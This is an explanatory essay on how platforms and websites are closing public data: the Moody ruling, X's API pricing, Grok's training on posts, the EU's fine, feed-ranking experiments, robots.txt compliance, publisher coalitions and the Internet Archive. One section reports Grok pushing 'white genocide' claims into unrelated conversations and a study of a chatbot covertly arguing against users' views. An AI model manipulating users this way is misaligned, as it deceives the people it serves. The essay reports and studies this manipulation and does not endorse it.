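In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court considered laws in Florida and Texas that limited how large platforms could moderate posts. The Texas law, for example, forbade them to remove or demote a post because of its viewpoint. The Court compared curating a platform's main feed to a newspaper choosing articles or a parade organiser choosing marchers. It reasoned that choosing and arranging other people's speech is expression, so a state can't interfere merely because it wants a better balance of views. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts because they had not examined everything the laws covered.

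*Packingham* and *Moody* are compatible because both restrain the government. *Packingham* limits its power to keep people off a platform, and *Moody* limits its power to make a platform carry their posts. Neither decision gives users a right against X if it bans them or makes their posts harder to find.

*Moody* left room for regulation. EPIC's *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* argues that the ruling clearly protects only a platform's enforcement of its own content standards. The Court did not address feeds that respond solely to what users do, not to content standards. In June 2026 a federal judge sent the Florida case to trial. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida's *Order Denying Summary Judgment* (2026) holds that the First Amendment covers feeds that mix human standards with algorithms. It adds that a platform that mainly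 shows people whatever keeps them engaged might still face significant regulation.

The Florida law also forbids platforms from placing posts by or about candidates above or below other posts. The judge called compliance "literally impossible", since any list puts some posts above others. Florida replied that it meant chronological order, but that favors whoever posts most often, as in the example of the ten charities. Ranking by an owner can reduce this overuse, but it gives the owner more control.

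### The end of free data

Twitter was once among the easiest large platforms to study, because it offered free data through its API. Reuters journalist Dang reported in 2023 that academics could collect about 10 million posts a month. *Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy* (2023) describes academics' access to the full archive as unlimited.

In February 2023 Twitter announced that it would end free access to its API. More than 83 organisations and 450 individuals asked it to reconsider, according to the Knight Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research Urges Twitter to Keep API Free*. The new prices ran from $100 to $42,000 a month. *Auditing the Compliance* lists a basic tier of $200 for 15,000 posts a month. On that plan, a researcher would need about 56 years to collect as many posts as were once free in a single month, by Dang's figure.

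That September, the coalition behind the letter surveyed 167 researchers for Reuters. They reported 30 cancelled projects, 47 stalled ones and 27 that had moved to other platforms. Another 47 were continuing, some with little prospect of fresh data. Researchers hurt by the change were probably more likely to respond, so the survey shows real damage but not the share of all research affected. A majority of respondents also feared legal action. Two months earlier, X had sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that criticises its moderation. A federal judge dismissed the suit in March 2024.

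Reddit announced charges for API access soon after Twitter did, and *Post-Post-API Age* (2025) credits Twitter with starting the trend. Researchers who used Twitter data, like the developers of Reddit apps, had relied on permission that a company could withdraw. The researchers' loss is the clearest case of enclosure on X, because outsiders used to have broad access to the record of public debate and now mostly don't.

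### One owner for the posts and the model

Musk founded the AI company xAI in 2023, and its chatbot, Grok, answers questions inside X. In July 2024 users discovered that a default setting let the company train Grok on their public posts. In August, after Ireland's data protection regulator went to court, X agreed to stop using posts it had collected from European users that spring and summer. In June 2025 X changed its developer terms to forbid other companies from training AI models on its posts.

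X closes its users' posts to rival developers while its owner uses them to develop AI. Reddit at least sells its users' posts to competing AI companies. Rivals can't count on buying posts from X, and the people who wrote them have even less chance of bargaining over a price, because no sale takes place.

The company has changed hands repeatedly:

- In March 2025 xAI took over X in an exchange of shares.
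- In February 2026 xAI merged with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company.
- In June 2026 SpaceX sold shares to the public for the first time, and talk of a merger with the carmaker Tesla began at once, as Popa (2026), in *SpaceX-Tesla merger talk turns serious after the IPO*, reports.
- In July 2026 xAI became SpaceXAI, according to Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*.

The Tesla merger was still under discussion in October, according to Rao and Hoffman (2026) in *SpaceX and Tesla mega-merger under discussion*. Control has changed much less than ownership. Anyone can now buy a small stake in the company that runs X, but Musk can outvote all the other shareholders combined. He has 84 percent of the votes at SpaceX and would have about 74 percent after a merger if his special shares carried over, according to Parekh's (2026) newsletter post *AI*.

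### Europe's fine

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first penalty under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. A Japanese-language summary, *EUがXにDSA史上初の制裁金1億2000万ユーロを科した*, lists three grounds:

- X sold its blue "verified" badge without meaningfully checking who the buyer was.
- Its public database of advertisements lacked information that researchers need to detect scams and propaganda.
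- It barred researchers from public data, which hindered the study of risks in the EU.

The badge is a case of pollution, because it once helped readers judge who was speaking and lost much of that value when impostors could buy one. The other two grounds concern outsiders' ability to check what happens on X, which corresponds to Ostrom's principle of monitoring. None of the three grounds concerns which political views X promotes.

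X asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026). The Commission replied that it was ready to defend the fine (AFP, *EU says ‘ready to defend’ X fine*, 2026). The fine was about $137 million, or 0.3 percent of what Musk paid for Twitter. The law allows fines of up to 6 percent of a company's annual worldwide revenue, so the Commission could impose a much larger one if X still refused to comply.

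### What ranking does to opinion

An owner's control of the feed matters for public debate only if ranking affects what people see or think. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that tested this in the summer of 2023 without X's cooperation. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's chronological feed or its algorithmic feed, which adds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

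Before the experiment, 24 percent of participants used the chronological feed. Those who switched to the algorithm moved towards conservative positions, compared with those who stayed. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, they moved by 0.12 standard deviations, which would take someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile if opinions follow a bell curve.

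Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect on the people who had been using it, probably because it had already changed whom they followed. The algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted traditional media, and users who followed conservative activists because of it kept following them after it was turned off. This helps explain why a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 found no political effect from switching people to a chronological feed.

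The results don't show that Musk tilted the feed on purpose. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study that found Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content in 2016, long before Musk bought the company. The results also come from about 1,200 people who had chosen the chronological feed and may respond differently from most users.

Neither switch affected how people felt about the other party. But Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) found such an effect in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* when they changed one type of content instead of the whole feed. They ran the study on X during the 2024 US election campaign, and *Science* published it in 2025. The 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feeds. An AI model scored each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic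 practices, and flagged posts with at least four.

After three days without changes, the extension reordered some participants' feeds for a week. In one experiment, it pushed the flagged posts far down, which cut exposure to them by 91 percent. In another, it added more of these posts, which raised exposure by 23 percent. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

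| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in warmth after the experiment | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.15 to 4.06 | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term trend in American partisan hostility. The confidence intervals only just exclude zero, and nobody knows whether the effect lasts beyond the week. Still, flagged posts were only about a tenth of the posts participants had been seeing, and almost three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. The reordering didn't significantly change how long people spent on X or how often they shared posts, though the experiment could have missed a small drop in either.

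The two experiments support a limited version of the enclosure argument. An owner can slightly shift some opinions and feelings without telling anyone, but other outcomes hardly change. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) found that a week on a different X timeline substantially changed the news people saw, but not their attitudes towards the platform or their news environment.

Ranking also affects who gets attention, even if nobody's opinion changes. In a simulation, *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) found that a chronological feed reduced engagement but spread it more evenly among the accounts people already followed.

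### Covert persuasion by a chatbot

The owner of X also controls Grok, a chatbot that could influence people in conversation. In May 2025 Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects such as baseball, and users noticed at once. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether a subtler chatbot would be more persuasive.

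Researchers built a chatbot service and had people use it for four weeks to build their trust in it. They then randomly divided 3,160 of these users into three groups for another eight weeks. One group's chatbot secretly argued against each user's view of a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and people in one of those groups each had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

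Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the open conversation moved it by 0.36. In votes on a payment of $1,500 a month, these are shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The confidence interval for the 1-point shift is −1.6 to 3.7, so the covert argument may have had no effect on votes.

Covert persuasion was weak mainly because the chatbot had few chances to argue. After five weeks, only a third of its users had encountered an economic topic. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60 percent had encountered one, usually in only a few conversations.

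AI can be very persuasive once people engage with it. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI beat championship debaters and raised nearly three times as much for charity as professional canvassers. But a feed can show a subject to all its users without waiting for an opening in a conversation, as a chatbot must. This may be why X's feed shifted opinions more than covert argument did, although the two studies measured different opinions. A company that owns both could use the feed to raise a subject and the chatbot to discuss it. The late changes that Velez and colleagues made to their service suggest that this would increase exposure, but nobody has tested how far it would change minds.

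### Ways to loosen the owner's control

The main alternatives act on different parts of the owner's control.

| Alternative | What changes | Who pays | Where control remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties to share data | Outsiders can check the platform | The platform and research funders | With the platform |
| Third-party ranking | Users choose who orders their feed | Users, donors or the ranking's maker | With the platform, which supplies the posts |
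| ActivityPub | Many servers exchange posts | Each server's operator, often from donations | With each server's administrator |
| AT Protocol | Users can change host, app or ranking separately | So far mostly Bluesky's investors | With Bluesky, which runs most of the network |
| Public platform | No private owner | Taxpayers | With the public body that runs it |

A duty to share data is the most modest of these remedies and the only one that already applies to X. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to give qualified researchers access to public data. This access can reveal a biased feed but not correct it. X's fight over the fine also shows how slowly a platform may comply. The United States has no equivalent law.

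Third-party ranking would let people keep their audience on X while choosing who ranks their feed. Piccardi and colleagues' browser extension shows that this can work without X's permission, with a delay of about three seconds when the feed first opens. But the extension worked only in desktop browsers and could rearrange only the posts that X sent. The researchers had to take extra posts from other participants' feeds because they couldn't access all the posts on X. X could also break such a tool by redesigning its site, so a dependable version would need a legal right of access.

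Open protocols go further by separating the network from any one company. ActivityPub, a standard from 2018, works somewhat like email. A user on one server can follow and reply to people on others, and each server's administrator sets its rules and may block other servers. Mastodon, the best-known software built on it, lets users take their followers to a new server, though their old posts stay behind. Many servers rely on volunteer moderators, as Reddit does, and a server may close if its operator runs out of money or no longer wants to maintain it.

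The AT Protocol, which Bluesky developed, divides the work of running a social network among separate services. One stores a user's posts, another collects posts from across the network, and others rank or label them. Users can pick a feed that a stranger designed, or move their account to a new host and keep their posts and followers. In principle this removes much of what keeps people on X, but most accounts are on Bluesky's own servers, and most people use its app, where the company decides whom to ban.

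These networks are still small. Bluesky announced in late 2025 that it had 40 million registered accounts, though many were inactive, and Mastodon servers had under a million active users a month. X's executives have put its monthly audience at around 600 million. Threads, a rival to X that exchanges some posts through ActivityPub, had 400 million monthly users in August 2025, but Meta owns it. An open protocol lets people leave a service without losing touch, but it doesn't stop most of them from gathering on one company's service.

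A public platform would replace the private owner with a government or a body it funds. From 2022 to 2024 the EU's data protection supervisor ran EU Voice, a Mastodon server where EU institutions could post. Despite its public funding, it closed because no other institution would take it over.

In the United States, X may remove lawful posts because *Moody* protects its editorial choices, but a government that ran an open forum would be bound by the First Amendment. It generally could not remove lawful abuse because of the opinion it expressed. Users would gain rights against the owner that they lack on X, but would probably see more of what moderators now remove. Public money could instead pay for servers and moderation that independent groups control, which would limit both the government's power over debate and its duty to host lawful posts it would rather remove.

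## Web crawling rules and the closing of websites

Reddit and X could each close a large store of public writing because each site had a single owner. The rest of the web has millions of owners. Most of them tell crawlers what they want through robots.txt, a file that has existed since the mid-1990s and became a formal internet standard in 2022.

### How robots.txt works

A crawler that follows the standard reads a site's robots.txt before it visits any other page. A site that wants to keep out the crawlers with which OpenAI and Anthropic collect training text could publish these three lines:

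```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: ClaudeBot
Disallow: /
```

The first two lines name the crawlers, and the slash in the third stands for every page on the site. Crawlers not listed in the file may still visit any page, so the owner has to learn about each new one before refusing it. An asterisk in place of the names would apply the rule to all crawlers, including those that put the site in search results.

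A robots.txt file is only a request. A crawler that ignores it can still download a site's pages unless the owner sets up a separate block. A crawler also reports its own name, so it can pass for an ordinary browser by giving a false one. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) note in *Consent in Crisis* that all the major search engines obey the file anyway. Obeying it steers them away from useless pages, such as endless online calendars, and gives sites less reason to use technical tricks against crawlers.

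In return for copying a site's pages, search engines sent it visitors, who might see its advertisements or buy a subscription. Conroy writes in *Making AI search smarter* that for nearly 30 years "being discoverable and getting paid were the same thing". As long as that was true, few site owners needed a file that could do more than point crawlers to the right pages.

### Pages copied for each visitor

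Conroy's employer, Cloudflare, delivers and protects pages for more than 20 percent of the web, so it can count both the pages that a company's crawlers request and the visitors who arrive from that company's services. It divides the first number by the second.

| Pages crawled per visitor sent | January 2025 | January 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 286,930 | 47,778 | 484 |
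| OpenAI | 1,217 | 1,308 | 782 |
| Perplexity | 55 | 111 | 4,049 |
| Google | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

The 2025 figures come from PPC Land, and the others come from the *GEO Data Report, October 2026* by SEOmator, which sells search-marketing tools. At the October ratios, for every 10,000 pages each company crawled, a site would get about 2,600 visitors from Google, 21 from Anthropic and two or three from Perplexity.

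The ratios can change quickly. Anthropic's fell as its chatbot, Claude, began to cite and link to web pages. Perplexity's answers also link to their sources, but its crawler's share of AI traffic rose nearly fifteenfold between June and October 2026, and the number of visitors it sent to websites did not rise as much. The French developer Mistral had one of the lowest ratios in early 2026, but Cloudflare counted no visitors from it from August onward.

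Google's ratio hardly differs between the three dates, but Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said in May 2025 that Google had gone from two pages per visitor a decade earlier to fifteen. Cloudflare's published data put the figure at 5.4 that July, and PPC Land points out that the company has never reconciled the two numbers. A flat ratio doesn't prove that sites are getting as many visitors as before, since it would also stay flat if Google's crawling and referrals fell at the same rate. The Pew study of Google's AI summaries is more direct evidence. Besides the halving of clicks on ordinary links, it found that people clicked a link inside the summary only 1 percent of the time, as Conroy notes.

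The ratios also make AI companies appear to send fewer visitors to websites than they do. Cloudflare identifies where a visitor came from using the Referer header, which browsers send to show the previous page. Many apps don't send it. In October 2026, ChatGPT's links largely stopped passing it on, and OpenAI's ratio more than doubled. But visits from ChatGPT to SEOmator's own site, which identifies them with a separate tag, rose 48 percent that month. A crawler that only collects training text has no links that could send visitors to a site, so its ratio depends entirely on how much it copies.

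### How much of the web has closed

The best baseline for the closing of websites is the audit by Longpre and colleagues, which used old versions of robots.txt files and terms of service to track 14,000 web domains behind three public training datasets, month by month from 2016 to April 2024. One of the datasets was C4, a large collection of web text from 2019. By April 2024, sites that supplied more than 28 percent of the text from C4's largest and best-maintained sources had fully blocked the crawlers of at least one of seven organisations, up from under 3 percent a year earlier. Across all of C4, including millions of small sites, the April 2024 share was about 5 percent. Terms of service restricted the use of 45 percent of C4, though most crawlers don't read them.

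The 28 percent figure counts text that sites closed to at least one AI crawler. Sites barred OpenAI from 25.9 percent of the text from C4's main sources, Anthropic from 13.3 percent and Meta from 4.1 percent. The figure therefore mostly reflects refusals of OpenAI, and a developer with a lesser-known crawler could still have copied much of the same text with permission. News sites closed fastest. The share of news text that came from sites refusing AI crawlers rose from 3 percent in 2023 to nearly 45 percent a year later.

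Nobody appears to have repeated the audit on the same scale, but Cloudflare scanned 4,367 robots.txt files from leading sites on 26 October 2026. SEOmator reports that 14.6 percent of them disallowed OpenAI's training crawler from at least part of the site, and about 10 percent disallowed it from the whole site. These percentages look lower than the 2024 ones, but they are shares of files, not of text. If nine blogs with 1,000 words each admit a crawler and a newspaper with 91,000 words refuses it, the crawler is shut out of 10 percent of the sites and 91 percent of the text.

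The scan also shows that site owners now distinguish more finely between crawlers than they used to. More sites refused OpenAI's training crawler than explicitly allowed it (639 to 363), but slightly more allowed its search crawler, which can send them readers, than refused it (332 to 292).

Some site owners no longer rely on asking crawlers to stay away. *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* (Southern, 2026) reports that Reuters and *Time* now block every AI crawler that isn't on an approved list. Previously, a crawler could enter unless the site had named it as blocked. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has also blocked AI training crawlers on its customers' new domains unless the owner decides otherwise. Across Cloudflare's network, the share of crawler requests that ended in a refusal or a similar error rose from 33.1 percent in January 2026 to 38.9 percent in October, though these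 figures include requests for pages that don't exist.

### Whether crawlers obey

TollBit, a company that tracks AI crawlers, found in a report on the second half of 2025 that 30 percent of scrapes broke explicit instructions in robots.txt, according to Macpherson and Tumadóttir. PPC Land cites a later TollBit finding, reported in August 2026, that 15 percent of AI page fetchers in Europe reached addresses that sites had disallowed. The two figures cover different regions and may count different things, so they don't show that compliance improved. TollBit also sells tools that control and charge for crawlers' access, so it stands to gain if robots.txt doesn't work.

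For *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives* (2025), Taein Kim and colleagues changed the robots.txt files on their university's websites and observed 130 bots that identify themselves for 40 days. The bots obeyed strict instructions less often than mild ones, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. Bots that hide their identity are harder to study. In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of using an undeclared crawler that looked like an ordinary browser. Perplexity disputed the accusation.

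Part of the disagreement is about what robots.txt covers. A program that fetches one page because a user asked about it acts more like a browser than like a crawler that copies a whole site, and some AI companies treat it that way. But the result can look the same as crawling to the site's owner, because the program reads the page and the user never visits it.

### What a refusal costs each side

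An AI developer that obeys every opt-out may lose less than publishers hope. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Dongyang Fan and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models, one on a full set of web text and the other on the same set without the sites that had opted out by January 2025. The difference in general knowledge was close to zero, but leaving out the major publishers made the models worse in specialised fields such as biomedicine.

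The models had 1.5 billion parameters, far fewer than commercial ones, and the tests did not measure knowledge of recent events. Within those limits, the result suggests that ordinary web text has many substitutes. A publisher has more bargaining power if it owns scarce material, such as medical research, or new material, such as this morning's news.

Blocking AI crawlers can hurt publishers too. Those that did so lost about 7 percent of their weekly traffic within six weeks, according to a study by researchers at Rutgers Business School and The Wharton School, reported by PPC Land. The researchers attribute the loss mainly to people seeing the publisher's name less often in AI answers, and only partly to missing clicks from those answers. The estimate has changed a great deal since an earlier version of the study, which put the loss at 23 percent of monthly visits for large publishers.

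Together, these findings mean that each publisher does best by staying open to AI crawlers, even if all publishers would earn more by blocking them together. Suppose ten news sites report the same election result and a chatbot needs only one of them to answer a question about it. If one site blocks crawlers alone, it loses 7 percent of its readers and the chatbot uses the other nine. If all ten blocked them, the AI company would have to pay somebody.

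That helps explain why publishers are organising. In October 2026, more than 40 new members, including *The New York Times*, the news agency AFP and *The Economist*, joined SPUR, a coalition that is setting standards for how AI companies use and pay for news (Stanciuc, 2026, *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news*). This resembles the agreements among Ostrom's fishers, except that the fishers were limiting their own catch, while publishers are limiting what others may take. If the publishers also set a common price, they could form a cartel that raises costs for readers and small AI developers.

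### The Internet Archive

The Internet Archive, a non-profit library, has saved copies of web pages since 1996 and shows them to the public through its Wayback Machine. It has lost access to many news sites because of a dispute between publishers and AI companies.

Deck and Tameez (2026), in *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access*, found 382 news sites whose robots.txt files disallowed at least one crawler associated with the Internet Archive. Of these, 342 were local, and many belonged to five of the seven largest local newspaper owners in the United States. No publisher has confirmed to them that an AI company took its articles from the Wayback Machine.

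The count in January had been 241, and heise online's *Fighting AI training* puts the increase in blocking sites at more than 50 percent. The true rise may be smaller, because Deck and Tameez searched more sites the second time and added a crawler, Heritrix, to their list. They also count sites that block a crawler the Archive says it doesn't use. Those sites evidently meant to shut the Archive out but may not have succeeded.

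Publishers see the Archive as a way for AI companies to get around their crawling restrictions. A newspaper can refuse OpenAI's crawler on its own site, but that refusal doesn't apply to the Archive's copies of its articles, as the developer Nick Heer points out in Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026). Robert Hahn, who runs licensing at *The Guardian*, worries most about the Archive's API, which would let an AI company collect articles in a structured form, and considers the Wayback Machine "less risky". Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of *The Atlantic*, fears that small AI developers as well as big ones would get the archived articles. Other publishers never singled out the Archive; the *Financial Times*, for example, blocks any bot that tries to copy its paywalled articles.

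The Internet Archive goes too far when it calls these concerns unfounded because publishers have no evidence that anyone has used it as a back door to their content. Longpre and colleagues name the Archive among the non-profits whose data AI developers have taken for training, so a publisher can reasonably worry before it has proof. The Archive's better argument is that it already limits bulk downloads and watches for scraping, and that its terms permit only scholarship and research. A publisher that wants more protection could ask the Archive to restrict the API further and still let it save pages.

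The damage from blocking is easier to establish. B. J. Mendelson, who edits a newsletter in a part of New York State with few surviving newspapers, relies on archived articles from outlets that have closed. About a quarter of the web pages in a Pew study covering 2013 to 2023 had disappeared. The Archive estimates that it has saved roughly 15 percent of those, or only about four of every hundred pages studied, but it may hold the only copies. If the Archive fails to save a page before it changes or vanishes, unblocking the crawler later can't recover it.

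Research on crawling also depends on the Archive. Longpre and colleagues could measure how robots.txt files had changed only because the Wayback Machine had kept the old versions. As more sites block the Archive, it becomes harder to measure how much of the web has closed.

### How two enclosures feed each other

This sequence fits the distinction that Macpherson and Tumadóttir draw between extractive and defensive enclosure. Macpherson works for Public Knowledge, a US advocacy group, and Tumadóttir for Creative Commons, which writes the licences that Wikipedia and Stack Overflow use. In their account, AI companies practise extractive enclosure when they take what they can from the open web, sometimes by ignoring robots.txt or hiding who they are. Website owners respond with defensive enclosure, using blocks, lawsuits and paid licences. The text that remains free to copy is then scarcer and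 often worse, because owners tend to hold back their most valuable material first.

They count several other practices as extractive enclosure, including exclusive licensing contracts, lawsuits against rival scrapers, lobbying against laws that would require companies to disclose training data, and products that answer users without sending them to the source. The term fits exclusive contracts much better than it fits chatbots that answer from an article. Exclusive contracts take access away from others, as the enclosure of the English commons did, while these chatbots reduce the publisher's income without taking away anyone's access.

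Defensive enclosure, which closes pages directly, affects some developers more than others. A company that copied an article in 2019 still has it after the publisher blocks its crawler in 2026, whereas a company founded in 2026 has to pay or do without. Newcomers and university laboratories often rely on Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes free copies of a large part of the web. In the October scan, 12.5 percent of robots.txt files disallowed its crawler, almost as many as disallowed Anthropic's. Macpherson and Tumadóttir therefore fear that large AI developers and large content owners will strike a new bargain that shuts out everybody else.

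Google has a further advantage. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear report in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that Google uses one crawler for both search and AI, so a site that blocks it risks disappearing from search results. They estimate that Google can reach about twice as much of the web as other leading AI companies. All three write for Cloudflare, which sells tools for blocking crawlers, but any site that gets most of its visitors from Google does risk losing them if it blocks the crawler. The Next Web (2026) adds that Microsoft's Bing crawler and Apple's crawler raise the same problem.

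### What the new standards can express

Noroozian and colleagues argue that sites need at least a way to give AI crawlers, search engines and archives different instructions. Several groups have tried to write better rules than robots.txt allows. Their proposals differ most in the consequences for companies that ignore the rules.

| | What an owner can express | Who enforces it | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
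| robots.txt | Which crawlers may visit which pages | Nobody, unless a law or contract refers to it | Nearly all large sites |
| IETF AI preferences | Yes or no to AI training and to search | Nobody, unless a law or contract refers to it | Still a draft in August 2026 |
| Really Simple Licensing | Licence terms and prices for different uses | Courts, or a network company that blocks crawlers without a licence | Over 1,500 organisations backed it by December 2025 |
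| CC signals | What the owner wants in return, such as credit or support | Mainly social pressure | Proposed in June 2025 |
| Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl | A price for each page request | Cloudflare, which withholds the page | Private test from July 2025, now being reworked |
| EU code of practice | Nothing new, but signatories promise to obey robots.txt and similar signals | The European Commission, through the EU's AI Act | Most leading US developers signed, but Meta refused |

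The Internet Engineering Task Force, or IETF, which maintains many of the internet's technical standards, has had particular trouble agreeing. Its working group on AI preferences failed to reach consensus on an earlier draft and cut the proposal down to essentials, as IETF notes from a March 2026 meeting show. The version of August 2026, Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, has only two categories. An owner who wants search engines but not AI training would write:

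```
train-ai=n, search=y
```

The draft defines search as helping people find a page, with a link to it, and excludes writing summaries. Summarizing doesn't count as training either, unless the system also adjusts a model's parameters. Website owners therefore have no way to refuse the use that does most to replace visits, in which a chatbot fetches a page and answers from it. The draft also has no category for archives.

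Two other rules in the draft matter for shared resources. First, when several parties state preferences about the same file, any "no" overrides a "yes". If a photographer lets anyone train on a picture but the website hosting it does not, the "no" applies. Second, a contract can override the "no". A platform could refuse AI training on its users' posts in general but sell permission to one company, as Reddit has done, and the standard would treat both as valid. Keller and Thomson also state that the draft doesn't "ensure that preferences are followed".

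Really Simple Licensing, or RSL, lets an owner put a link in robots.txt to a file of licence terms. The owner can ask for nothing, for credit, or for payment, either each time a crawler takes a page or each time an AI system uses it in an answer. A collective organisation can negotiate for many owners, as music-licensing societies do for songwriters. That would ease the bind of the ten news sites and the anticommons problem of bargaining with millions of owners one by one. But the file can only request payment, and when version 1.0 came out in December 2025, no leading AI developer had promised to pay.

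Creative Commons designed CC signals for people who want to keep sharing their work. Owners could ask an AI developer to give credit, support them directly, support the wider commons or keep its own model open. Existing Creative Commons licences serve these owners badly because, as Noroozian and colleagues explain, they were designed to spread works and don't distinguish between purposes. The signals depend on developers caring about their reputation among the people whose work they use. The signals also have the same monitoring problem as Wikipedia, because outsiders can't see what goes into a developer's training data.

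Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl lets website owners charge crawlers for access instead of relying on their operators' goodwill. When a crawler requests a page, Cloudflare responds with a price and "402 Payment Required", a web status code that had gone almost unused. The crawler gets the page only if it accepts the price in its next request. According to Cloudflare's *Introducing Pay Per Crawl (private beta)* (2025), owners set the price and choose which crawlers to charge.

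A year later Cloudflare began to move away from charging per crawl because the number of crawls is a poor measure of value. At one cent per crawl, an article fetched once and cited in 10,000 answers earns one cent, while a page fetched 100 times and never used earns a dollar. Crawlers also pay for wasted requests, since by Cloudflare's estimate more than half of well-behaved bots' requests are for pages that haven't changed since the last visit. The replacement, Pay Per Use, pays owners when their content appears in an answer or a search result. Conroy calls it an experiment. Its first partners, Ceramic.ai and You.com, are small search companies, not the developers that do most of the crawling.

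However it charges, Cloudflare has become a private gatekeeper between much of the web and the companies that copy it. Weiss and colleagues mention that nearly 80 percent of leading AI companies are also its customers. Site owners can leave Cloudflare, which limits its power over them, but it isn't accountable to readers or archives, and its default settings now determine what many small sites allow.

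The EU code of practice, published in July 2025, commits AI developers that sign it to obeying robots.txt and other widely accepted signals. European copyright law lets companies copy works for data mining unless the owner has reserved that right, for example in machine-readable form. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, while xAI accepted only the chapter on safety. The code is voluntary, but the AI Act itself requires developers to have a policy for respecting such reservations, and under its timetable the Commission could begin imposing fines in August 2026. A line in robots.txt can therefore carry legal weight in Europe that it lacks in the United States.

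### Payment or free reading

In the United States the main legal question is whether copying for AI training is fair use, which needs neither permission nor payment. Courts consider why someone copied a work, what kind of work it is, how much they took and whether the copying harms the market for it. Two federal judges in California disagreed about market harm in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, though keeping a library of pirated ones was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of harm. He thought that a fair use defence would often fail if AI-written competitors flooded the market.

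The argument for payment is that new writing needs funding. If readers get a newspaper's reporting from a chatbot, the newspaper loses the income that paid for the reporting, and too little is eventually produced. Weiss and colleagues count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023 and credit the blocks on crawlers with giving publishers leverage, but they concede that licensing is unlikely to replace all the revenue publishers have lost. Licensing revenue also goes mostly to large owners. A blogger whose pages attract 1,000 crawls a month would earn $10 a month at one cent per crawl.

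The argument for letting machines read websites for free starts from the fact that copying content does not use it up. Fair use protects search engines, archives and researchers as well as AI companies, so a rule that makes OpenAI pay could make all of them pay. At one cent a page, a billion pages cost $10 million. A leading AI developer could easily pay that, but the cost would end most university projects. Requiring payment might therefore strengthen the companies it was supposed to restrain. Macpherson and Tumadóttir want to preserve fair use for this reason, even though they think the old exchange has broken down.

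Both arguments are stronger for some uses than for others. A charge is easiest to justify when an AI service answers from a current article and keeps the reader from visiting, because that use competes directly with the source. It is hardest to justify for an archive, which competes with almost nobody and preserves what the owner may lose. Training is an intermediate case. Fan and colleagues' results suggest that developers would do without most sites that asked for money, so a charge on training would bring those sites little income while keeping out researchers who can't pay. Wikimedia made a similar distinction in its court brief, accepting training as fair use but not a chatbot's retrieval of pages without credit.

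Charging by use requires a site to know who is requesting its pages and why, and neither robots.txt nor the IETF draft can verify either. Web Bot Auth, a newer method, has crawlers sign their requests cryptographically, so a site could admit the Internet Archive and refuse an imitator. Cloudflare checked 114,605 leading domains in October 2026 and found signs of Web Bot Auth on 0.1 percent of them.

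## Data held by communities, trusts and cooperatives

Robots.txt and its proposed successors give a choice to website operators, who often did not write the content on their sites. Individual writers have little bargaining power, because adding or removing one article makes almost no difference to an AI model. Under stewardship, an organization accountable to the contributors, or to the people who should benefit, holds the data or the right to license it and decides who may use it.

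### Te Hiku Media's recordings

Te Hiku Media is a radio station in Kaitaia, in the far north of New Zealand, that belongs to five Māori tribes. Since 1990 it has recorded its own shows and important community meetings, including many interviews with elders who are native speakers of Māori. *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora*, the station's 2022 article about its work, describes how it digitised thousands of hours of this audio and then found that transcribing it by hand took too long. In 2018 the station won public funding to teach computers to transcribe the recordings.

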